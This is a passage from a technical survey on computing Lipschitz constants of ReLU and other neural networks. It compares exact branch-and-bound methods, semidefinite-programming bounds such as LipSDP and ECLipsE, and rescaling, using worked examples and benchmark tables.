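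For example, when x − 1 is written as ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x), the first version returns 2, because both neurons can be on at x = 1. The second leaves out that point and returns the correct value, 1. But if the distance is too large, the program may miss a narrow region where the slope is greatest. Sbihi and colleagues report no numerical results, so it is unclear how large a network a solver could handle in this form.

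### LipBaB: cutting up the input space

LipBaB also uses branch and bound, but it computes its own bounds and handles every ℓp norm, including the Euclidean one. It starts with the whole input region and uses intervals to sort the neurons into always on, always off and undecided.

Plain intervals can be very loose because they ignore that neurons depend on the same inputs. If two neurons both output x, and x lies between −2 and 2, plain intervals only show that their difference lies between −4 and 4. Bhowmick and colleagues therefore store each neuron's input as a linear expression for as long as possible, which shows that the difference is x − x = 0. At an undecided neuron, they introduce a new variable for its output.

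LipBaB bounds the constant on a piece of the input space by replacing each neuron's slope with an interval: [1, 1] if the neuron is on, [0, 0] if it is off and [0, 1] if it is undecided. Multiplying the matrices with interval arithmetic gives a range for every entry of the Jacobian. LipBaB then forms a matrix U from the largest absolute value in each range, and ‖U‖ is the bound for the piece.

This bound is valid because no entry of any Jacobian J on the piece is larger in absolute value than the corresponding entry of U. For any vector v, let |v| be the vector of its entries' absolute values, which has the same norm as v. Each entry of Jv is, in absolute value, at most the corresponding entry of U|v|, so J cannot stretch v by more than a factor of ‖U‖.

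The algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. Take the piece with the largest bound.
2. If it has no undecided neurons, stop. The network is affine on this piece, so the bound is the exact norm of its Jacobian, and no other piece can exceed it.
3. Otherwise, choose an undecided neuron in the earliest layer that has one. With all earlier layers fixed, it switches along a flat boundary that cuts the piece in two.
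4. Use a linear program to check that both parts contain points and whether the cut has also settled the state of other neurons. Then compute a bound for each part.

In the example, both neurons are undecided at first. The Jacobian 4a_1 − a_2 lies between −1 and 4, so the bound is 4. Splitting on the first neuron cuts the region at x = 0. For positive x, the second neuron must be on too, so the Jacobian is exactly 3. For negative x, the first neuron is off and the second is undecided, so the bound is 1. The piece with the largest bound has no undecided neurons, so the algorithm returns 3 without splitting the other piece, which contains two linear regions.

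If the network has p linear regions inside the input region, LipBaB creates at most 2p − 1 pieces, counting the original region. In the example, the limit is 5 and LipBaB created 3. Like LipMIP, it gives a valid upper bound if we stop it early. To compute a global constant, we start with every neuron undecided and no constraints on the input.

The result of an exact algorithm still depends on the accuracy of the linear-programming solver. Bhowmick and colleagues used a tolerance of 10⁻⁷ and warn that in very rare cases the solver may accept a piece that contains no points. The result could then be too large, but it would remain a valid upper bound.

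They tested four small classifiers. The first region was a unit cube with four inputs, and the others were cubes of side 0.1 with ten inputs. These are the results for the Euclidean norm:

| Hidden neurons | First bound | Exact constant | Time for exact constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 6.8 | 0.09 s |
| 25 | 13.0 | 9.5 | 0.28 s |
| 45 | 102 | 40.1 | 3.4 s |
| 90 | 140 | 19.5 | 79 s |

For the largest network, LipBaB's first bound was seven times too large. The algorithm took 19 seconds to guarantee a value within a factor of two of the exact constant, 26 seconds for a factor of 1.5, and another 53 seconds to finish.

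A good lower bound does not make the search much faster. Splittgerber evaluated the Jacobian at five million points before starting ExLipBaB on a network with 24 hidden neurons. The largest norm was 1.677, close to the exact constant L = 1.74. With this lower bound, the algorithm stored far fewer pieces but needed just as many iterations, because it always splits the piece with the largest upper bound and so never splits one whose bound is below L. A lower bound removes only pieces that the algorithm would not have split anyway. The running time therefore depends on how many pieces have an upper bound above L, and reducing it requires better upper bounds.

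### Activation functions other than ReLU

ExLipBaB works for any continuous, piecewise linear activation function, including max-pooling and GroupSort. GroupSort divides a layer's neurons into small groups and sorts the values within each group. With groups of two, it is also called MaxMin.

Sorting is popular in networks designed to have a small Lipschitz constant. It only rearranges values, so the Jacobian of a sorting layer preserves the length of every vector, whereas ReLU can shrink a signal by setting parts of it to zero.

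For MaxMin, the algorithm splits a piece according to which of two values is larger. A group of g values has g! possible orders, so splitting on a group of four can create up to 24 pieces. As a check, Splittgerber ran ExLipBaB on the four ReLU networks from the LipBaB paper and obtained the same constants to more than ten decimal places.

### How far off are the other methods?

Exact values let researchers measure the error of faster methods. Jordan and Dimakis trained 20 networks, each with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons, to tell handwritten ones from sevens. For each network, they computed local Lipschitz constants on 20 ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.1, in which every pixel may change by up to 0.1. They also tested networks with ten inputs, trained on synthetic data, over the whole unit cube.

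The table introduces three methods. LipLP is LipMIP's first relaxation. FastLip propagates intervals through the forward and backward passes without splitting. LipSDP uses semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation.

| Method | Time, digits | Error, digits | Error, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient at 1,000 random points | 0.3 s | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER | 21 s | −37% | +28% |
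| LipMIP | 69 s | 0 | 0 |
| LipLP | 0.2 s | +39% | +362% |
| FastLip | 0.002 s | +63% | +388% |
| LipSDP | 21 s | +114% | +39% |
| Greedy SeqLip | 0.02 s | +120% | +99% |
| Product bound | under 0.001 s | +213% | +997% |

CLEVER's estimate was too low for the digits and too high for the synthetic data, so it can err in either direction. LipLP and FastLip gave the most accurate upper bounds on the small balls, but LipSDP and SeqLip did much better on the unit cube. This is probably because a small region fixes the state of many neurons, which helps LipLP and FastLip. LipSDP and SeqLip compute a global value, which doesn't improve when the region shrinks.

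These errors make LipSDP, SeqLip and the product bound look worse than they are, because all three bound the Euclidean constant, while LipMIP computed the ℓ∞ constant. Jordan and Dimakis converted the three bounds by multiplying them by √d, where d is the number of inputs (√784 = 28 for the digits). This is valid because the absolute values of d numbers never add up to more than √d times the numbers' Euclidean length. The conversion is exact if all gradient entries have the same size, but it makes the result 28 times too large if only one entry is non-zero. The errors in the table combine this looseness with that of the methods themselves.

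The problem is larger in their results for the ℓ1 norm. They list errors of about +16,000% for LipSDP and SeqLip on the digits, and say they used the same factor of √d, which is 28 here. But the ℓ1 norm needs no conversion, because the largest entry of a vector never exceeds its Euclidean length. Without that factor, the LipSDP error would be about +480%.

Splittgerber makes a fairer comparison by computing global Euclidean constants for networks that predict the age of abalone (a shellfish), the quality of wines and the number of bikes rented.

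| Data and activation function | Hidden neurons | Product bound | LipSDP | Exact constant | Time for exact constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, ReLU | 32 | 14.27 | 11.22 | 11.21 | 21 s |
| Wine, ReLU | 24 | 5.86 | 1.84 | 1.74 | 37 s |
| Bikes, ReLU | 44 | 30,848 | 5,895 | 10,802 | 10.9 hours |
| Abalone, MaxMin | 32 | 10.41 | 8.83 | 4.49 | 6 min |
| Wine, MaxMin | 24 | 3.78 | 2.87 | 2.79 | 2.4 s |
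| Wine, MaxMin | 48 | 6.10 | 4.70 | 4.23 | 6 min |

The product bound was between 1.3 and 3.4 times the exact constant. These networks have only two or three hidden layers, so the bound's errors multiplied across few layers. LipSDP was within 11% of the exact constant in four of the six cases and almost twice as large for the abalone network with MaxMin. For the bike network, its value is below the exact constant because it comes from a variant of LipSDP that isn't guaranteed to give an upper bound. Jordan and Dimakis also used this variant.

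### Running time and the size of the input region

The time an exact computation takes depends on more than the number of neurons. Splittgerber's wine network with 24 ReLU neurons took longer than the abalone network with 32, and the bike network with 44 took almost 11 hours. Splittgerber suggests that more complex data lead to networks with more linear regions. The computation did not finish within 12 hours for a wine network with 48 ReLU neurons, or within 24 hours for a bike network with 44 MaxMin neurons.

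LipBaB took only 79 seconds on a network with 90 neurons. Different networks and computers may explain part of the difference, but LipBaB also searched only a cube of side 0.1, while these runs covered all possible inputs. Splittgerber tested the effect of the region directly on the wine network with 48 MaxMin neurons by limiting each of its 11 inputs to a range around zero.

| Range of each input | Exact constant | Time |
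|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 3.32 | 5.1 s |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 3.61 | 40 s |
| −0.4 to 0.4 | 4.12 | 136 s |
| −1 to 1 | 4.23 | 365 s |
| Unlimited | 4.23 | 377 s |

Restricting the computation to the smallest region cut the time from 6 minutes to 5 seconds, because far fewer boundaries between linear regions cross that region. The constant also fell by 22%, which would give a larger certified radius for the same margin. The certificate would be valid only for perturbations that stay inside the region.

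Small regions also made exact results possible for somewhat larger networks. Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP on networks with 8 inputs, 120 hidden neurons and 100 classes, over ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.1. Computing the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the correct class's score and the other scores took 98 seconds on average. Combining all the comparisons in a single norm reduced the time to 6 seconds, but the result was about five times larger.

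The largest network with an exact result appears in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022). It had 16 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons each. On an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.01, LipMIP finished in 8 seconds and LipBaB in 3. LipMIP took 404 seconds at a radius of 0.05 and had not finished after 1,000 seconds at a radius of 0.1.

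Another approach computes an upper bound and then checks whether it is exact. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai and colleagues, 2023) does this with semidefinite programming. The programs become intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so the method first replaces the network with a smaller one that behaves identically near the chosen input. This replacement again relies on a small region.

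### Better bounds through bound propagation

The running time depends largely on how tight the upper bounds are, so Shi and colleagues replace LipBaB's intervals with tighter bounds from linear bound propagation. This method was already common in software that verifies the outputs of neural networks, and they apply it to the backward pass as well.

Consider an undecided neuron with slope s between 0 and 1, and suppose that the derivative t arriving from the later layers lies between −1.5 and 1.5. The next step needs the product s·t. Interval arithmetic only shows that s·t lies between −1.5 and 1.5, whatever t is. Shi and colleagues use two sloping lines instead:

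t/2 − 0.75 ≤ s·t ≤ t/2 + 0.75.

The gap between the lines is 1.5, half the width of the interval. At t = 1.5, for example, they bound the product between 0 and 1.5. The bounds are also linear in t, so the method can combine them with other neurons' bounds before substituting numbers. Shi and colleagues prove that no other pair of straight lines gives a tighter bound for this step. They then split on undecided neurons, starting with those likely to improve the bound most.

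An exact algorithm that stops early still gives a valid bound, but sometimes a much looser one than the product of the layer norms. On a network with 128 hidden neurons and a radius of 0.1, the product bound was 33.0. LipMIP's bound was 102.6 after 1,000 seconds, and LipBaB's was 30.6 after about a minute, while Shi and colleagues' method gave 16.3 in 14 seconds. On a network with eight layers of width 32, the unfinished LipMIP run gave a bound of 18,938, compared with a product bound of 181 and a bound of 30.3 from Shi and colleagues.

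Bound propagation does not always reach the exact value, even with splitting. At a radius of 0.05, it stopped at 15.82, well before its time limit, while the exact constant was 15.71. This is probably because each split fixes one neuron's state but leaves the ranges of the others unchanged, so some impossible patterns remain.

The method handles much larger networks. For a six-layer convolutional network trained on the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, it lowered the average bound from 365 million (the product bound) to 1.05 million in 30 seconds. For a similar network trained on TinyImageNet, which has somewhat larger photographs, it lowered the average bound from 87 million to 25,000 in 137 seconds. No exact values are available for these networks, so the remaining error is unknown.

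These bounds apply to the ℓ∞ norm, and Shi and colleagues warn that the method may give much looser bounds for the Euclidean norm. They also found the method difficult to extend to networks with tens of convolutional layers trained on full-size photographs.

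## Can semidefinite programming give tight bounds at a bearable cost?

Exact algorithms are slow because they have to work out which activation patterns an input can produce. Semidefinite programming avoids this search because, like the formal constant, it does not depend on which patterns are possible. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, the best-known method of this kind. It runs in polynomial time, and two of its three variants give guaranteed upper bounds. The obstacle is the size of the matrix it needs, and much of the later work tries to avoid handling that matrix whole.

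### From a slope condition to a matrix

Take two inputs to a ReLU network and compare one neuron's behaviour on both. Suppose the neuron's own input differs by u and its output by z. The slope of ReLU is always between 0 and 1, so z lies between 0 and u. One inequality expresses this, whether u is positive or negative:

z · (u − z) ≥ 0.

For an activation function with slopes between α and β, the inequality becomes (z − αu)(βu − z) ≥ 0, so the method also covers tanh, the sigmoid and leaky ReLU. Biases cancel when we take differences, so we ignore them from here on.

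Let d be the difference between the two network inputs and e the difference between the two outputs. We want the smallest ρ for which ‖e‖² ≤ ρ‖d‖² always holds, because √ρ is then a bound on the Lipschitz constant. LipSDP gives each neuron j a multiplier λ_j ≥ 0 and looks for multipliers that make

‖e‖² + Σ λ_j · z_j(u_j − z_j) ≤ ρ‖d‖²

true for every d and every choice of the numbers z_j, including choices that no network could produce. For differences that the network does produce, each term of the sum is zero or positive. Leaving the sum out can then only make the left side smaller, so ‖e‖² ≤ ρ‖d‖².

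Each u_j is a weighted sum of the z values from the previous layer (or of the entries of d), and e is a weighted sum of those from the last hidden layer. Moving everything to the right-hand side gives a quadratic expression in d and the z_j. This expression corresponds to a symmetric matrix, and it is never negative exactly when the matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The matrix's entries depend linearly on ρ and the multipliers, so minimising ρ is a semidefinite program, and a solver can find its global minimum.

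A poor choice of multipliers makes the bound larger but never wrong, provided the matrix condition holds. Greedy SeqLip offers no such guarantee.

For a network with one hidden layer, we can remove the inequality and compute the best ρ for given multipliers directly. In its appendix, *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) derives a formula equivalent to

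ρ = the largest eigenvalue of ¼ · M_1ᵀ Λ (Λ − M_2ᵀM_2)⁻¹ Λ M_1,

where Λ is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers. If we set every multiplier to 2‖M_2‖², the result is at most ‖M_1‖²‖M_2‖², the square of the product bound. The best multipliers can only improve on that, so LipSDP is never worse than the product bound.

### The bound for the small network

The small network has the weights M_1 = (1, 1)ᵀ, M_2 = diag(4, 1) and M_3 = (1, −1). Let p_1 and p_2 be the changes in the outputs of the first hidden layer, and q_1 and q_2 those of the second. The multipliers 33, 5, 2 and 15 give

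(q_1 − q_2)² + 33·p_1(d − p_1) + 5·p_2(d − p_2) + 2·q_1(4p_1 − q_1) + 15·q_2(p_2 − q_2) ≤ 17.29·d²

for all values of the five variables. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most √17.29 ≈ 4.16. With the best multipliers, the bound is 4.15. That is slightly above the formal constant of 4 and well below SeqLip (5) and the product bound (8), though the true constant is 3.

The excess over 4 has a geometric explanation. *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) derives the dual of LipSDP, a second, equivalent form of the semidefinite program. In effect, the dual replaces the numerical changes in the neurons' values with vectors, and products with inner products. The condition z·(u − z) ≥ 0 then means that z lies in a ball whose diameter runs from the origin to u. On a line, that ball is the interval from 0 to u, as it should be. In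 a plane it is a disc, so z can point in a different direction from u.

In the small network, let d be an arrow of length 1. In the optimal solution, q_1 has length 3.98 and is turned about 7° to one side of d, while q_2 has length 0.31 and is turned about 112° to the other side. Their tips are 4.15 apart. On a line, q_2 could never point away from q_1, so the distance is largest when q_2 is zero, which gives the formal constant of 4.

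### One multiplier per layer, per neuron or per pair

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three variants, which differ in the number of multipliers. LipSDP-Neuron is the version described so far. LipSDP-Layer uses the same multiplier for all neurons in a layer, and LipSDP-Network adds a multiplier for every pair of neurons.

| Variant | Multipliers for n neurons | Multipliers for n = 3,000 in one layer | Value for the small network |
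|---|---|---|---|
| LipSDP-Layer | one per layer | 1 | 5.61 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | n | 3,000 | 4.15 |
| LipSDP-Network | n(n + 1)/2 | 4.5 million | 3 |

The LipSDP-Network variant is invalid, although it appears to find the true constant here. Giving the second neuron in the first layer a bias of −1 raises the true constant to 4, as we saw earlier, but the variant ignores biases and still returns 3.

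The error lies in the inequality for pairs of neurons. Suppose two neurons use the same activation function and receive the values s and t at a single network input. The difference between their outputs then lies between 0 and s − t, because the function is increasing with slope at most 1. LipSDP-Network applies the same rule to changes between two network inputs, where it can fail. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, give an example with two ReLU neurons. The input of one rises from −1.5 to 0, so its output stays at 0. The input of the other rises from 0 to 1, and so does its output. The first neuron's input rose by 0.5 more than the second's, but its output rose by 1 less. (In their notation the disputed expression equals −3, not −2 as printed, but any negative value disproves the rule.)

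They also construct a network for which the bound fails completely. Up to a constant, it computes

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1),

a smooth bump whose steepest slope is about 0.93. Changing x changes the inputs of both neurons by the same amount. According to the false rule, their outputs then also change by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. LipSDP-Network therefore accepts any positive number, however small, as a bound. In reality the two neurons are on different parts of the tanh curve, because their biases differ.

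LipSDP-Network also gives values below the exact constant for trained networks. Splittgerber's value of 5,895 for the bike-rental network, against an exact 10,802, came from LipSDP-Network, and the two valid variants did not converge. For the wine network with 24 ReLU neurons, LipSDP-Network gave 1.30, against an exact 1.74. The near-exact value for the abalone network with ReLU also came from LipSDP-Network, so it is not evidence that the valid variants are equally accurate.

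Removing the pairs makes the theorem correct, and Pauli and colleagues restate it with one multiplier per neuron. From here on, LipSDP means LipSDP-Neuron unless otherwise stated.

### How far above the formal constant can it be?

Wang and colleagues (2022) prove that, for a network with two affine layers and a single output, the LipSDP bound is at most √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 times the formal constant. This holds for any number of inputs and neurons.

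For such a network, finding the formal constant means choosing n slopes of 0 or 1 that maximise the length of a vector. A change of variables turns the slopes into signs, +1 or −1. The semidefinite program replaces each sign with a unit vector, which makes the problem easy to solve but may raise its maximum. To limit how much, we draw a random direction and replace each unit vector with the sign of its inner product with that direction. For a convex quadratic such as the squared length, Yurii Nesterov showed in 1998 that these signs achieve on average at least 2/π of the semidefinite program's value. The best signs do at least as well as the average, so the squared bound is at most π/2 times the squared formal constant, and the bound is at most √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 times the formal constant.

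The triangle network from the hardness proof shows a typical gap:

f(x) = ReLU(x_1 + x_3) + ReLU(x_2 − x_1) + ReLU(−x_2 − x_3).

With all three multipliers equal to 3, the formula for one hidden layer gives ρ = 2.25, so the bound is 1.5, which is 6% above the true constant of √2 ≈ 1.41. In the vector form, the three signs become unit vectors 120° apart, an arrangement that no choice of signs can reproduce.

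Input changes measured in the ℓ∞ norm need a different semidefinite program, because we have to choose signs for the inputs as well as the neurons. Alexander Grothendieck proved in the 1950s that replacing two sets of signs with unit vectors raises the maximum of such a problem by at most a fixed factor. The exact value of this factor is unknown, but it is below 1.783. Wang and colleagues show that the same factor limits the error of their ℓ∞ bound, again for two affine layers and one output. For ℓp norms with p strictly between 1 and 2, there is probably no such constant factor.

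These factors are probably the best possible. For the underlying matrix problems, improving on the √(π/2) guarantee is NP-hard, and improving on Grothendieck's constant is NP-hard if the unique games conjecture, a widely used assumption in complexity theory, is true.

The guarantee compares the bound with the formal constant, so it doesn't limit the gap between the bound and the true constant if the worst pattern is impossible. The two constants are equal, however, for two-layer networks that are input-convex or in which the rows of M_1 are linearly independent. For these networks, LipSDP gives the true constant to within 25% in polynomial time. With three or more affine layers, as we saw, no such guarantee for the true constant is possible unless P = NP.

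For deeper networks, the evidence for LipSDP's accuracy comes from experiments. Fazlyab and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on handwritten digits and found that LipSDP gave tighter bounds than SeqLip. They also report that their bounds nearly coincide with what they call a lower bound on the true constant, ‖M_K ⋯ M_2 M_1‖, which is the Jacobian norm with every neuron on. For a ReLU network, this need not be a lower bound on the true constant, since there may be no input that switches every neuron on. But it is always a lower bound on the formal constant, so the close agreement shows that LipSDP's bounds were close to the formal constant on those networks.

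### One row for every neuron

The matrix in LipSDP has one row and one column for each input and each hidden neuron. Standard solvers use interior-point methods, which move towards the solution through the inside of the permitted region and factorise large matrices at every step. Fazlyab and colleagues timed these solvers on networks with one hidden layer.

| Hidden neurons | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
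|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 s | 3 s |
| 1,000 | 28 s | 18 s |
| 2,000 | 201 s | 146 s |
| 3,000 | 735 s | 473 s |

Doubling the number of neurons from 1,000 to 2,000 multiplied the time for LipSDP-Neuron by about seven, which is close to cubic growth. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) also describes the computational complexity of such a program as cubic in the number of neurons. This growth is polynomial, unlike the worst case for the exact algorithms, but the amount of computation still increases quickly.

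Reducing the number of multipliers saves surprisingly little time. With 3,000 neurons, LipSDP-Layer has one multiplier but takes almost two thirds as long as the variant with 3,000. Handling the matrix takes most of the time, and the matrix is the same size in both variants.

Fazlyab and colleagues cut deep networks into short sections, bound each section separately and multiply the bounds. With five-layer sections, they bounded a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons each in about 12 minutes. The sections are independent, so several computers can share the work. But multiplying the bounds reintroduces the weakness of the product bound at every cut.

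Even so, the improvement over the product bound can be very large. Kuang and colleagues cite a plot by Fazlyab and colleagues for a random network with 100 layers, cut into sections of six, where the product bound is more than 10²⁰ times too large. That is a factor of about 1.6 per layer.

### The same bound without the large matrix

Most entries of the large matrix are zero. A neuron's input depends only on the layer immediately before it, so the only non-zero blocks are those for a single layer or for two neighbouring layers. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this structure, known as chordal sparsity, to split the matrix condition by writing the quadratic expression as a sum of smaller ones, each involving only neighbouring layers. If none of the smaller expressions can be negative, neither can their sum.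 Conversely, for matrices with this arrangement of zeros, such a split exists whenever the full condition is satisfied. The bound therefore equals LipSDP's.

A network with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons then needs matrices with about 200 rows instead of one with more than 1,000. The saving grows with depth, but using smaller matrices doesn't help with a single very wide layer. The solver also still has to compute all the smaller matrices together, because neighbouring ones overlap. According to Wang, Hu and colleagues, these methods still cannot handle practical networks for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, a much larger collection of full-size photographs.

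Wang, Hu and colleagues' own method, LipDiff, replaces the matrix condition with a penalty. The new objective is the bound plus a fixed number times any amount by which the largest eigenvalue of a certain matrix exceeds zero. If the fixed number were too small, violating the condition would make the minimum too low. When the input change has length at most 1, the weights limit how far each neuron's output can move. Adding these limits to the problem leaves its solution unchanged and lets the researchers calculate a large enough number for the penalty.

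The minimum of the penalised problem gives the same bound as LipSDP, and ordinary gradient methods can search for it in software such as PyTorch. Each step needs only the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, which the Lanczos algorithm can estimate by repeatedly multiplying a vector by that matrix. This takes much less memory than the factorisations of an interior-point method, and the saving made it possible to run the computation on ImageNet networks.

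LipDiff can start from multipliers that reproduce the product bound and improve them step by step. Every value of the penalised objective is at least its minimum, so we can stop at any time and still have a valid upper bound, provided we compute the largest eigenvalue accurately. The Lanczos algorithm, like the power method, approaches this eigenvalue from below, so the final value needs a more careful calculation to support a guarantee.

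### Choosing the multipliers layer by layer

Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, also begin with an exact split of the large matrix condition, but they then fix the multipliers one layer at a time. The split works like Gaussian elimination. Starting from S_0 = I, they compute

S_k = Λ_k − ¼ · Λ_k M_k S_{k−1}⁻¹ M_kᵀ Λ_k

for each hidden layer k, where Λ_k contains that layer's multipliers (here divided by ρ). Each S_k has to have only positive eigenvalues. The squared bound is then the largest eigenvalue of M_K S_{K−1}⁻¹ M_Kᵀ. No matrix is larger than a layer, and S_k passes on everything that the next layer needs to know about the earlier ones.

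If we chose the multipliers of all layers together, this recursion would give exactly the LipSDP bound. ECLipsE instead chooses each Λ_k to minimize the largest eigenvalue of M_{k+1} S_k⁻¹ M_{k+1}ᵀ. This requires only a small semidefinite program per layer, so the running time grows in proportion to depth. Each choice accounts only for the next layer, so it may not be the best one for the whole network.

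In the small network, ECLipsE gives the first layer the multipliers 1.88 and 0.12. These give the tightest bound on the change in the second layer's inputs, which can be up to √17 ≈ 4.12 times the change in x. But they don't depend on the output layer, which subtracts one path from the other. The final bound is 4.64, compared with 4.15 for LipSDP.

Passing S_k forward is essential. ul Abdeen and colleagues also consider splitting the condition into a separate problem for each layer, with nothing passed between them. Each solution is then the layer's squared spectral norm, and their product is the square of the product bound.

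A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, needs no semidefinite programs. It gives all the neurons in layer k the same multiplier,

λ_k = 2 / ‖M_k S_{k−1}⁻¹ M_kᵀ‖,

so the whole calculation consists of matrix products, inverses and spectral norms. For the small network it gives λ_1 = 1, λ_2 = 0.083 and a bound of 5.88. That is slightly worse than LipSDP-Layer's 5.61, since ECLipsE-Fast also uses one multiplier per layer but doesn't optimise them together. Xu and Sivaranjani report that their algorithms are up to several thousand times faster than earlier semidefinite methods on deep networks, with bounds close to theirs or better. Better bounds are possible because, for deep networks, they compared their algorithms with methods that cut the network into sections.

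Syed and Hu, in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), keep the recursion of ECLipsE-Fast but use other formulas for the multipliers. Wang, Seiler and colleagues review these closed-form bounds in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026). One group of formulas uses Gershgorin's theorem, which bounds a matrix's eigenvalues using the sums of absolute values in each row. These sums are quick to compute and allow different multipliers for different neurons. Other formulas scale the matrices by their spectral norms or shift their diagonal entries. The resulting bounds are often tighter than those of ECLipsE-Fast, with similar memory use. All of them are valid and quick to compute, so a user can try several and keep the smallest.

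### Local slopes

All the methods so far let every ReLU slope range from 0 to 1, because they cover all possible inputs. In a small region of inputs, many neurons never switch, so their slopes are known. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) extends the layer-by-layer method to use a separate slope range for each neuron.

The method applies to a ball of inputs around a chosen centre. At each layer, it uses the bounds found so far to limit how much each neuron's input can vary within the ball, then works out the range of possible slopes. The narrower slope ranges give tighter bounds for the next layer. Unlike the global methods, this method uses the biases.

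In the small network, for example, if the input stays within 0.5 of x = 1, both first-layer neurons receive inputs between 0.5 and 1.5, so they are on and have slope 1. One second-layer neuron receives inputs between 2 and 6 and the other between 0.5 and 1.5, so both are on too. With every slope fixed at 1, the bound equals the Jacobian norm, 3, which is exact. In their experiments, Xu and Sivaranjani likewise found that the bounds approached the Jacobian norm at the centre of the ball as the ball shrank.

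Computation time still grows only linearly with depth, and a closed-form version avoids semidefinite programs. But the bound holds only inside the ball, so each photograph to be certified needs its own calculation. In a large ball most neurons can switch, so the advantage over a global bound disappears.

### Rescaling the neurons

Kuang and colleagues question how much of the improvement really needs semidefinite programming. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number k multiplies its output by k as well: ReLU(kx) = k·ReLU(x). We can therefore multiply all the weights into a neuron and its bias by k, divide all the weights out of it by k, and leave the network's function unchanged. In matrix form, for any diagonal matrix D with positive entries,

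M_2 ReLU(M_1 x + b_1) = (M_2 D) ReLU(D⁻¹M_1 x + D⁻¹b_1).

The product bound does change, because the new matrices have different spectral norms. By choosing an extreme scale for one neuron, we can make the bound arbitrarily large for almost any network without changing its outputs. A large product bound may therefore be due more to how the weights are scaled than to the function itself.

We can also use this freedom to make the bound smaller. In the small network, suitable scales change the weights to

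M_1 = (2, 1)ᵀ, M_2 = diag(1, 1), M_3 = (2, −1).

For positive x the output is still 4x − x = 3x. The three spectral norms are now √5, 1 and √5, so the product bound falls from 8 to 5, which equals the SeqLip bound. No other choice of scales gives less than 5.

To get below 5, a method has to use the fact that slopes cannot be negative. Spectral-norm bounds use only the fact that slopes are at most 1 in absolute value. If slopes could be anything from −1 to 1, the Jacobian 4·a_1·c_1 − a_2·c_2 could reach 5, and the rescaled product bound would be exact. LipSDP excludes negative slopes, which lowers its bound to 4.15.

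LipSDP-Neuron gives the same bound whatever the scales, because its multipliers adjust automatically. If a neuron's values double, its multiplier falls to a quarter. LipSDP-Layer and ECLipsE-Fast cannot adjust like this because all the neurons in a layer share one multiplier. ECLipsE has a separate multiplier for each neuron, but the scales affect the quantity it minimises at each layer. These last three methods all give tighter bounds on the small network after rescaling.

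| Bound for the small network | Original weights | Rescaled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 8 | 5 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 5.88 | 4.43 |
| LipSDP-Layer | 5.61 | 4.32 |
| SeqLip | 5 | 5 |
| ECLipsE | 4.64 | 4.24 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 4.15 | 4.15 |
| Formal constant | 4 | 4 |
| True constant | 3 | 3 |

Kuang and colleagues tested rescaling on a three-layer ReLU network of width 100, trained on handwritten digits. They used a standard optimiser to search for the scales that minimise the product bound.

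| Method | Bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 26.78 | not reported |
| Rescaled product bound | 21.94 | 31 s |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 min 46 s |

Rescaling achieved 54% of ECLipsE's reduction in about a ninth of the time. They expected LipSDP to take several times longer than ECLipsE. For networks trained with an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, they report almost no gap between the rescaled product bounds and those from the semidefinite methods.

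ECLipsE's bound was still 19% lower than the rescaled one, which would increase a certified radius by 23%. For a single finished network, that improvement may well be worth four extra minutes. Semidefinite programming compares less favourably when someone needs thousands of bounds or the network is much wider.

Rescaling also gives a valid bound for tanh and other activation functions with slopes of at most 1 in absolute value, even though rescaling the network itself would change its outputs. The activation functions enter the Jacobian only as diagonal matrices of slopes, and diagonal matrices commute. Inserting D and D⁻¹ around each slope matrix therefore leaves the Jacobian unchanged, and we can multiply the norms of the rescaled weight matrices as before.

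## What makes the computation impractical for large networks?

Most of the networks in the previous sections had at most a few thousand neurons. A single layer of an image classifier can have hundreds of thousands, and its weight matrix may not fit in a computer's memory.

### One layer of AlexNet

AlexNet, the image classifier from 2012, takes in photographs of 227 × 227 pixels with three colour values each. Its first layer has 96 filters, each a block of 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights, and moves them across the photograph four pixels at a time. Each filter stops at 55 × 55 positions and produces one weighted sum at each. CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, the notes of a Stanford course, work out the totals: 290,400 neurons but only 34,848 different weights, because all the neurons that use a filter share its weights. (The original AlexNet paper gives the width as 224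 pixels, but then the filter positions would not fit evenly.)

Written as a matrix, the layer has one row for each neuron and one column for each of the 227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587 input numbers.

| What we store | Numbers | Memory in single precision |
|---|---|---|
| The filters | 34,848 | 0.14 MB |
| The non-zero entries of the matrix | 105 million | 0.42 GB |
| The whole matrix | 4.5 × 10¹⁰ | 180 GB |
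| Its singular vectors | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ | 275 GB |

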